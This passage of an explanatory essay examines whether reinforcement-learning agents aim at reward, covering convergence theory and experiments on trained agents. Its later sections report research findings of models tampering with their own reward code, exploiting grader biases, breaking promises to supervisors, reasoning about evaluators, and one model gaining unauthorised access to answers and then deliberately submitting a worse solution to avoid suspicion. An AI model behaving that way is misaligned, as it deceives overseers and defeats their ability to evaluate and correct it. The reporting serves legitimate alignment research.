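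Turner agreed that the researchers' role was worth pointing out, but thought the selection pressure they exert was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. Also, researchers who choose methods by their scores on benchmarks where earning reward always coincides with doing the task will favour methods that do well at both. Their choice is therefore weak evidence of what the resulting policies would do if the two required different behaviour.

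### When to expect a reward-seeking policy

For a program that engineers build as a planner, the view predicts reward-seeking when:

- The planner scores futures by the reward it will receive. If it applies its present reward function instead, it may still exploit flaws in that function, but it gains nothing from rewriting it.
- Its model predicts where reward is available, including places where the designer did not intend it to be.
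- Its search reaches those places, or its estimates of later return already take them into account.

For a network whose aims come from training, the requirements are harder to check:

- The network can represent reward and work out how its actions affect it. Pretraining on human text makes this much more likely.
- Acting on expected reward earns more in training than doing the task does, by enough to cover the cost of working it out, and the exceptions vary too much for simpler habits to capture.
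- The policy sometimes acts on expected reward, so that updates have something to reinforce, and does not steer its own training away from such experiences.
- It pursues reward for its own sake. A policy that earns reward only to protect another aim can meet all the other requirements and still choose the task once training is over.

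## Whether the algorithms maximise reward in the mathematical sense

Most people in this dispute accept that RL training raises return, whatever the trained policy aims at. vonnik's definition relies on this claim, and Turner grants that in some settings training provably ends in the best possible policy. But this mathematical claim about the training target is true of only some RL algorithms.

### Problems small enough for a table

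The best guarantees are for problems in which a computer can store a separate number for every state. Value iteration keeps an estimate V(s) of the highest return obtainable from each state s, and repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) ← maxₐ E[R + γV(S′)]

where R and S′ are the reward and next state that follow action a. In a finite problem with a discount factor γ below 1, these estimates converge to the correct values from any starting point. An agent that then picks the action with the highest value in each state has an optimal policy.

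Suppose the can-collecting robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and can bin one per step in its aisle, while the test button, five steps away, gives 10 per press. With γ at 0.9, staying in the aisle forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Walking to the button and pressing it forever is worth 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59. If all the estimates start at 0 and the computer updates them together, each sweep carries the button's value one step further back. The button's value reaches the aisle on the sixth sweep, and the action with the highest estimated value there changes from binning cans to leaving.

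Value iteration does not require the robot to have visited the button, because it starts from a complete description of the environment. Each sweep also has to cover every state. Backgammon, an example from Sutton and Barto, has over 10²⁰ states, so one sweep at a million states per second would take about three million years.

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, needs no such description. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and after every step it applies

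Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here α is the step size. With a table, these estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state without end and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. (They must add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct any starting estimate, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variation averages out.)

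This guarantee concerns the estimates in the limit, and the reward collected during training can still be low. In one of the textbook's experiments, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent picks a random action one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the optimal policy, which takes the shortest route along the cliff's edge, so the random actions sometimes make the agent fall. Another algorithm, Sarsa, accounts for the random actions in its estimates, learns a longer, safer route, and earns more reward during training.

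Q-learning can also favour a bad action for a long time because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. In an example from Sutton and Barto, the agent can either end the episode with a reward of 0 or move to a state with many actions, each with rewards that vary widely but average −0.1. Some of those actions look good by luck, so the agent at first strongly prefers the worse option.

### What survives of the guarantee in real environments

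Turner argues that the convergence theorems have little bearing on real agents. If they applied to people, he writes, a learner would have to travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug there. But an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so he concludes that sensible agents will not explore that way and that the theorems don't apply to them "even in spirit".

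He illustrates this with value iteration, an awkward choice because it does no exploring. It would send the learner to the drug because its description of the world already includes the drug's reward. The objection is much stronger against Q-learning. A cleverer algorithm couldn't avoid the problem either, since Sutton and Barto note that any method guaranteed to find optimal behaviour in the general case has to keep trying everything.

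But "even in spirit" goes too far. Engineers can restart a simulated agent every time it dies, even a million times, so in a small simulated maze the theorem's conditions may hold closely enough to make it a good guide.

A weaker guarantee also holds outside simulators, but it covers only the actions the robot keeps trying. Suppose the robot never takes the stairs but keeps trying every action available on the ground floor. As long as its starting estimate of the value of taking the stairs is low enough, tabular Q-learning still converges to the policy that maximises return on the ground floor.

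### When estimates replace the table

A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so a table of values is useless to it. It needs function approximation, calculating values from a limited set of adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Changing a weight to correct the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

This is a problem for temporal-difference methods, which adjust each estimate towards a target that includes another of the agent's estimates. True gradient descent on the error would account for how changing the weights affects both the estimate and its target. The usual update ignores the effect on the target, so Sutton and Barto call it a semi-gradient method.

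They show how this can go wrong with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, where w is a single weight. The first state leads to the second with a reward of 0. If w is 10, the agent appears to have moved from a state worth 10 to one worth 20, so the update raises w. But this also raises the second estimate, by twice as much. Each update multiplies w by

1 + α(2γ − 1)

With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w has grown from 10 to about 22,000, although the agent has received no reward.

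The growth continues only if the agent keeps updating on this step and not on what follows it. That can happen in off-policy training, where the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. Baird's counterexample shows the same failure in a complete problem with seven states. All rewards are 0, and weights of 0 would give exactly the right answer, yet the weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even when the updates use exact averages instead of random samples.

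Training can become unstable when it combines function approximation, targets that use the agent's own estimates, and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad". Removing any one of the three can prevent the instability. For instance, the simplest temporal-difference method converges when it uses a linear function and data from the policy it is evaluating, though possibly to a poor answer. In a continuing task with γ at 0.99, the upper bound on that answer's mean squared error is 100 times the smallest error the linear function could achieve.

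Similar counterexamples show that Q-learning can diverge. As of 2018, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which it had diverged while the agent mostly chose the actions it currently estimated to be best, but nobody had proved that it couldn't. Even without divergence, better value estimates no longer ensure a better policy. When values are stored in a table, changing the policy to improve the value of one state cannot lower the value of another. Function approximation removes that guarantee, and the agent may keep switching between several fairly good policies.

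### Discounting without an objective

In all these cases one can at least say what a perfect algorithm would find. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, 2019) argues that one cannot do so for continuing tasks, an important class of problems with no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre.

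An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a single score for each. In discounted RL, a policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. This definition compares policies at each state rather than by a single score. Such a policy always exists in the tabular case. With function approximation, the agent may be unable to represent it, and there may be no policy among those it can represent that does at least as well as the others from every state.

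Suppose the robot alternates forever between a north room and a south room, spending one step in each. Its camera cannot tell them apart, so it must follow the same policy in both. Searching on the left finds three cans in the north room and none in the south. Searching on the right finds none in the north room and two in the south. With γ at 0.5, the returns are:

| Policy | Return from north | Return from south | Average reward per step |
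| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

Searching left is better from the north room and searching right is better from the south. Choosing at random between them doesn't help, because any shift towards one side lowers the return from one of the rooms. This robot therefore has no best policy under the definition.

Averaging the returns over the time spent in each room gives 3 for left and 2 for right, which are the average rewards per step divided by 1 − γ. Sutton and Barto prove in Section 10.4 of their textbook that this relation holds for continuing tasks in general. The discount factor therefore does not affect how policies rank under this average, and they conclude that it has "no role to play" in defining the problem. Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward directly.

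Common discounted algorithms do not maximise that average, because they choose the action with the highest estimated return from the present state. Naik and colleagues give an example in which one action brings a reward of 1 immediately and another brings 2 after five steps. The algorithm chooses the immediate reward when γ is 0.5 and the larger one when γ is 0.9, so the discount factor changes which problem it solves.

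A discount factor close enough to 1 would remove the conflict. Searching left is better from both rooms once γ is above two thirds. But the value needed depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the agent doesn't know beforehand, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

A policy that exactly maximises the discounted score can also be one that nobody wants. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with costs in place of rewards. An agent is five moves from a goal, and the moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. It can also stay where it is forever, at a cost of 1 per move. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15, while the cost of staying grows without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs about 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

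The title of the paper by Naik and colleagues is broader than its argument, which exempts tabular methods and tasks that come in separate episodes. They also keep the principle that an agent acts to maximise reward over its lifetime, but argue that discounting expresses it badly. The textbook is more cautious about replacing discounting with average reward, because methods that learn action values with function approximation are not guaranteed to improve the policy under average reward either. Defining the maximum properly therefore does not ensure that an algorithm will reach it.

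### The missing discount factor in policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, which seems to avoid these difficulties. REINFORCE, whose update Turner showed vonnik, follows the gradient of expected return on average, so small enough steps improve expected return. If the steps shrink suitably, it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no slight change would improve. A robot that bins cans and almost never presses the button can spend a very long time near such a policy. Convergence proofs also assume a limit on how sharply the policy's log-probabilities respond to its parameters, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that standard neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption.

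Discounting complicates this too. The correct gradient of the discounted return is

∇J = E[Σ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)]

where Q is the expected discounted return from step t onwards. The outer factor γᵗ gives later decisions less weight. With γ at 0.99, a decision at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent as much as the first. The textbook's version of REINFORCE includes this factor, but many modern algorithms leave it out.

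Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. The robot can illustrate their counterexample, which has two decisions. It enters a room with probability p and, once inside, bins a can with probability q, for a reward of 1. Its expected return is pq without discounting and γpq with it. The shortened update changes p in proportion to γq and q in proportion to p.

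No smooth function has those two slopes. For any smooth function, the slope in p changes with q at the same rate as the slope in q changes with p, but here the rates are γ and 1.

In this example, the robot's return rises even though the updates have no objective. Both slopes are positive, so the updates make the robot more likely to enter the room and to bin the can. An update can therefore tend to raise return without being the gradient of return or of any other function.

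In their other, more damaging counterexample, an agent has to use the same probabilities in every state, and γ is 0, so the update credits each decision only with its immediate reward. Always choosing the first action brings rewards of 1, −2 and 100, a total of 99. Always choosing the second brings −1, 2 and −100, a total of −99. At the first decision, the first action is credited with 2 more than the second. At the next, it is credited with 4 less, because the update leaves out the 100 that follows. The shortened update adds these differences together and so moves the agent towards always choosing the second action. That policy is the worst possible even by the discounted score, which counts only the first reward. The correct gradient would have left out the later decision and moved the agent towards the first action.

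A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that one can build similar examples with a factor of 0.99 if the episodes are long enough. They also examined eight popular algorithms in a standard software library. All eight omitted the outer factor. Only one of the original papers pointed this out, and two made false claims about the gradient.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* later summarises Nota and Thomas's result as showing that the shortened update is not the gradient of "any" objective, which is true in general but not in every case. When γ is 1, or when episodes last a single step, the omitted factor equals 1 and the update is the ordinary gradient. The theorem also does not cover complete algorithms that reuse old data or add further terms to the update. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the factor have worked well in practice,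 and regard the reason as an open question.

### A penalty for leaving the original model

Training a language model with RL can avoid the discounting problem by treating a whole answer as one action with one reward. But developers often change the objective in another way. They start from a model that already produces fluent text, and they subtract a penalty as the new policy moves away from it. For a given question, the training target becomes

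J = E[r(a)] − β E[log(π(a) / π₀(a))]

where a is an answer, π₀ is the original model's policy and π is the new one. Both averages are over the new policy's answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

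J = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The divergence is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*, which is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β).

Suppose the original model gives a certain answer 10 per cent of the time, and that this answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With β at 1, its best probability is

0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 0.23

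A policy that maximised reward alone would give the answer every time. Under this objective, that policy scores 1 − log 10, or about −1.30, whereas the policy that gives the answer 23 per cent of the time scores about 0.16. An algorithm that raised the probability to 100 per cent would therefore fail to maximise the objective it was trained on.

The result depends on β. When β is 10, the optimal probability is only about 11 per cent, so the reward hardly changes the model. When β is 0.1, it is above 99.9 per cent, and the policy is almost indistinguishable from a pure maximiser. When β is 0, there is no penalty, and the optimal policy is the one that maximises reward. Knowing that developers used RL on a language model is therefore not enough to know which optimum they were training towards.

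The best policy also depends on the original policy. If the can-collecting robot starts by pressing the button once in 1,000 tries, with rewards of 10 for a press and 1 for a can, the best policy presses it about 89 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 0.6 per cent when β is 5. If the original policy gives an action zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the reward.

The agent can still be described as maximising reward if the reward is now taken to be r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)). But this total is not reward in the textbook sense of a number that the environment computes from what the agent does, because the extra term depends on the policy's own probabilities.

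### What holds for every method

All of these algorithms use reward to calculate changes to the policy, including value iteration, a temporal-difference method whose weights are growing without limit, and the training of a language model held close to its original policy. In general, different rewards would have produced different updates. The textbook's 2018 edition calls reward "the primary basis" for altering the policy. That is too strong when a large β makes the penalty dominate, but the first edition's phrase, "a basis", is accurate in every case.

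Only some reinforcement learning updates reliably raise expected return, and fewer still provably reach the maximum. There is no such proof for Q-learning with a neural network, one of the field's best-known methods.

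## What experiments show about the aims of trained agents

Convergence proofs do not establish what a trained policy aims at, so researchers have to run experiments to find out. They did so first on agents in simple video games and later on language models. Several of these experiments let researchers distinguish an agent that aims at reward from one that aims at the task. It is much harder to determine whether an agent wants reward for its own sake.

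### What a test has to separate

An agent that earns high reward in training may aim to get the reward itself or only to complete the task that brings it. A test of which aim it has must make the agent choose between getting reward and completing the task, and the agent must be able to tell which option leads to which outcome.

A robot that follows its reward from the counter to the light switch may still want reward only as a means to something else. Suppose it likes roaming the office and has learned that engineers scrap robots with low scores. It will pursue reward as keenly as a robot that wants nothing else. To tell the two apart, the engineers would have to convince the robot that its score no longer affects anything else it wants, for instance because they have finished training and will never look at the counter again. If it then goes roaming, it was using reward as a means. Redwood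 Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other aims close to reward-seeking, such as wanting to be deployed, that a test would also have to rule out.

Reward hacking doesn't settle whether a model is seeking reward, either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, which it may do from habit, without any thought of reward. The same team points out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a model that does reason about what brings reward can behave well and never hack.

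### Coins, cheese and keys

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which brings the only reward, 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

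An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got the coin more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 cases that the researchers counted.

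These results show that an agent trained by RL does not necessarily pursue whatever its reward function rewards. They are weaker evidence about whether agents pursue reward itself. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin, the wall and the reward always came together, so an agent that pursued reward could not have learned whether the coin or the wall produced it. If it treated the wall as the source, it would run to the right, just like an agent that aimed only to reach the wall.

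Another experiment makes that explanation less likely, at least in the setting it tested. An agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Training had given it plenty of evidence that keys alone bring no reward. The agent seems to have learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although they were only a means to reward, much as Turner's account of credit assignment would suggest.

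The CoinRun agents also had a critic, a component that estimates return, alongside the component that chooses moves. The critic learned to value a particular location, while the component that chooses moves learned to go right. So even the part of the agent closest to a representation of reward did not determine where the agent went.

More varied training changes how the agents behave. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent would collect coins anywhere if they had been spread over the rightmost fifth of the training levels. The maze agents needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

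This bears on Christiano's argument that mismatches between reward and task favour reward-seeking policies. In CoinRun, the mismatch was between reward and running right, and it favoured agents that pursued coins. Pursuing coins earned all the available reward, so training did not favour pursuing reward more generally. The evidence supports Turner's view for small networks that learn by trial and error and have no concept of reward.

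### Language models that learned to cheat

Language models have a concept of reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws, beginning with tasks that rewarded flattery. They then gave the models a chance to edit the code that computed their own reward. By Turner's count, the models did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

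Models can therefore go from flattery to tampering, which gives some support to the conditional view. But a system that pursued reward by definition should have tampered nearly every time it could, and Turner counts the result in favour of his first thesis. That is reasonable, but the result does not show why a model left its reward function alone. It may prefer to do the task, think tampering is wrong, or never have considered it. It may also want reward but pursue it only by ordinary means. Turner acknowledged in December 2025 that there were no experimental data on this last possibility.

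Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model with a hidden objective. They taught it about supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. Højmark and colleagues summarise this as the model generalising from its beliefs about what reward models prefer. A habit formed by past reward can't explain the new behaviour, because no update had reinforced it. The result favours the conditional view, since the model had been taught where reward was supposedly available and acted on that information. But the researchers had set out to produce such a model, and Turner already thought that this would be easy.

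Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) studied reward hacking that models learned in production training environments, which are closer to ordinary practice. Models that had learned to cheat also misbehaved in situations unlike their training. Højmark and colleagues interpret such results as models treating approval from the grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) as a target separate from doing the task. But misbehaving more widely is not the same as seeking reward, and another finding supports Turner's view. Trainers can partly prevent the spread by instructing the model to cheat during training, so that cheating no longer goes against what they asked for. Cheating is rewarded with or without the instruction, so what the model learns must depend on more than the reward.

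### Turner's reply

As reports of cheating accumulated, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimisation target after all. He replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" had had two meanings since Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. One is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. The other is finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers to a set of software tests directly into a program. Turner calls the second specification gaming and thinks it accounts for nearly all observed cases, whereas his 2022 essay was about the first. He admits that he nearly confused the two himself, and that he had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong.

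He also does not accept a model's written reasoning as proof that it values reward for itself. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating the way AIs talk in its training text, or it may want reward as a means to something else. The model values reward for itself only if none of these explanations is right.

Gwern had already given the opposite explanation, that models such as Claude hack their rewards because they optimise reward. Other critics objected to Turner's distinction. One commenter pointed out that an AI that tampers with a scoring function could be said to game the specification "make this function return a low value", and doubted that the distinction was a natural one. Another suggested drawing the chain of causes that leads to reward and asking where on it the AI intervenes.

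For the can-collecting robot, the chain runs from an object in the bin to the counter's reading, and then to the signal that the learning algorithm receives. Putting paper in the bin interferes early in the chain, holding a magnet to the counter interferes later, and rewiring the signal interferes last. Describing where the robot interferes is clearer than using either of Turner's terms, but it doesn't identify the robot's motive. A robot may hold up the magnet from habit, or it may put paper in the bin because it has worked out that doing so brings reward.

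Turner is right that cheating on tests does not show that a model aims at reward. But it doesn't support his thesis either, because his account and Gwern's predict it equally well. Deciding between them requires evidence of what a model would do if it believed that something other than cheating brought reward.

### Reasoning about graders

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, describes how o3's reasoning changed during an RL run that was meant only to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. Researchers examined checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in the run. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight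 that lies outside the story of the task.

Metagaming became more common in tests of both capability and alignment, and in some of the tests it did so while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for the program it assumed would grade it. But successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments over the same period, so a model can evidently think more about reward without cheating more.

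In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. As the run went on, it mentioned being evaluated much more often. There was no such increase in a version where a low score would block deployment, so the model seems to have been responding to consequences rather than following a fixed habit of talking about tests.

Safety training had uneven effects. Between the end of the capabilities run and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in an impossible programming task. In the test about deployment, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Where metagaming fell, the model may have stopped reasoning this way, or it may only have stopped writing such thoughts down.

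Other developers have seen similar things. Højmark and colleagues cite several of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models:

- For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.
- For Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training. When researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.
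- Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

The second finding is the most informative because it shows a network that represents its grader and uses that representation to earn more reward. These are two of the conditions under which reward-seeking is expected on the conditional view. The behaviour in the third finding is odd for an agent that only maximises its score. It suggests the agent was concerned about what would happen if someone noticed, so the score may have been a means to something else.

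### Moving the reward

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match, as one might move the robot's reward to the light switch. The easy way is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 this way, it favoured the grader over OpenAI's leadership and over users, by 19 and 40 percentage points respectively. After they added a one-line prefix that encouraged thoughts about hidden tests, it leaned slightly against the grader.

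They therefore instilled false beliefs by further training. In outline, the method is:

1. Generate about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards one programming style. Generate as many in which another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
2. Train one copy of the model on both sets.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
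4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare the styles they use.

The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents only described the parties' preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The documents had to include a second party's preference because models given only one party's preference tended to attribute it to others too. Without the second preference, a model that aimed to serve its users might also have adopted the grader's style.

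The measure is a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here R is the share of answers in style f, G is the grader, D is the other party, and logit is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities run. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, Δ rose during the run in every pairing that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the others. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

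The next test concerns honesty instead of programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
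| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late one. Before the extra training, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. So learning that leadership wanted honesty made little difference to the late checkpoint when the grader wanted the task finished, but learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

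The researchers checked the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training of that copy.

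They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL on programming tasks and that had learned to cheat by altering the tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap in favour of the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so a narrow habit of editing tests does not explain the change. Turner's point that cheating need not come from aiming at reward still holds, but in these two cases, the training that taught the models to cheat also made them more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences.

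These are the strongest results so far for the conditional view. They also count against the expectation that ordinary RL will leave reward as a minor interest, because the preference for the grader grew during a real training run that wasn't meant to create it. But they don't meet Turner's test in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which is a reliable preference for reward without the task over the task without reward. In the promise test, breaking the promise finishes the task, so when the grader rewards finishing it, the agent can get the reward and complete the task by the same act. In the style tests, the agent can complete the task in either style. Turner's 2025 prediction also requires an attempt to influence the reward signal, and none of these results involves one.

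The choice between parties may also be less deliberate than it looks. In their written reasoning, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, which hardly came up. Not considering what users want is not quite the same as deciding against them, though considering only the grader is itself a sign of what the model attends to. The evidence for a trend also comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks.

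### As an end or as a means

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to Turner's test by putting reward in direct conflict with the task. The model is told to name an odd or an even number, while a field in the prompt indicates a reward for the other kind. Late in o3's capabilities run, the model followed the reward more often than it had earlier, and more often than the released o3 did. This tendency also grew when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". The model sometimes followed the reward even when it had been told in the prompt that this was misaligned behaviour or that a person would review its reasoning. The increase during training is less certain than the behaviour itself, since Højmark and colleagues found no consistent difference between early and late checkpoints across five tests of this general kind.

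Turner's first thesis is about what agents value "intrinsically and primarily", so it could still be true despite these results if the agents sought reward only as a means to something else. One commenter on the toy environment thought the model there did not. The commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to give itself away for the sake of a number, so this one was probably close to wanting reward in the task at hand.

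One of the researchers disagreed. The model might correctly judge that nobody would ever retrain it over such minor misbehaviour, so it was risking very little. A model with a long-term goal might also learn to pursue reward directly, because this works so well in training, and seldom need to think about that goal. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is". The usual next step would be to test the model's honesty in ways that distinguish the two motives. But almost any question that touched on reward led the model to speculate at length about what the testers wanted to see, and a reader could find support for nearly any motive in that speculation.

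## What an author who redefines reward owes the reader

vonnik also demands that an author who departs from Sutton's meaning of "reward" say so, and no experiment can meet that demand. Anyone who changes the meaning of a technical term should at least tell readers. Turner needed to do so only if he had changed the meaning of "reward".

### Reporting, stipulating and explicating

*Definitions* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts definitions by their purpose. A descriptive definition reports how people already use a word, so a poor fit with usage counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning without regard to earlier use. The entry's example is "raimex", a word made up to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so nobody can object that the definition is inaccurate.

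An explicative definition respects some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of explication in 1950. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he wanted the new concept to resemble the old one, to be exact, to be fruitful (roughly, useful for stating many general laws or theorems), and to be as simple as the other requirements allow.

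Astronomers explicated "planet" in 2006. They had found several bodies that resembled the nine known planets and had no agreed rule for classifying them. The International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition kept eight of the nine planets and excluded Pluto. Carnap accepted that an explication could exclude things the ordinary word had covered. His example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, was the word "fish", which had covered whales until biologists found a narrower class more useful.

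Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept does not solve the problem people had with the old one, and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems came from the vagueness of the old words. vonnik's complaint resembles Strawson's, since someone who wants to know whether agents optimise reward in Sutton's sense learns little from hearing that they do not optimise something else.

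### The same number under another name

Turner appears to have kept the textbook meaning of "reward". His essay opens with the textbook's definition, and its first thesis is about the "reward signal". When the can-collecting robot's counter sends a 1, the reward is 1 in both Sutton and Barto's usage and Turner's. The formula he showed vonnik contains the ordinary return.

Turner appears to redefine reward when he proposes replacing the "suggestive" word "reward" with "its substance: cognition-updater". This could be a new name for the number the agent receives, or it could define reward as whatever number updates the network. That definition would refer to a different quantity, which Sutton and Barto call the reinforcement signal and which can be zero when the reward is not.

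Turner evidently meant "cognition-updater" as a new name for reward, because he describes a person pressing a "cognition-updater button" when a robot puts trash in a bin, which is an ordinary way of giving reward. But the name includes a claim about what the number does, and Turner has already had to correct one such claim. Another name that still appears in the essay, "antecedent-computation-reinforcer", implies that reward only reinforces computations that are already there. He revised the essay in November 2022 because that is not true in general, a correction that a neutral label would not have needed.

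In 2024 Turner published a list of suggestive terms in AI. He included "reward", because it implies something attractive to the decision-maker, and "agent", because it implies volition. He also repeated old advice for programmers who call the main loop of a program "understand". The advice was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether they can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding, or to choose a name that describes what the loop does, such as "node-net-intersection-finder".

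"R" is an arbitrary label, like G0034, whereas "cognition-updater" is a description that suits REINFORCE but is misleading for a planner that chooses actions by their predicted reward. Turner has therefore replaced a word that suggests the agent wants the number with one that suggests the number is only used for training. In his 2024 essay, he accepted that some established terms are necessary for communication, but asked readers to use better ones at least in their private thoughts.

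So Turner denied that reward has one of the roles the textbook gives it, marking good and bad events for the agent, but he did not redefine reward. Someone who thinks this role is part of the word's meaning could call his proposal an explication. The new concept would be similar to the old one, since every reward keeps its value, but little more exact, because R was already exact. Its main merit would be fruitfulness, if it led researchers to ask what trained policies pursue.

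### The words that did need defining

Turner gave special meanings to two other terms and defined one of them properly. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines "reward optimizer" near the beginning and uses the choice between pizza and reward to explain it.

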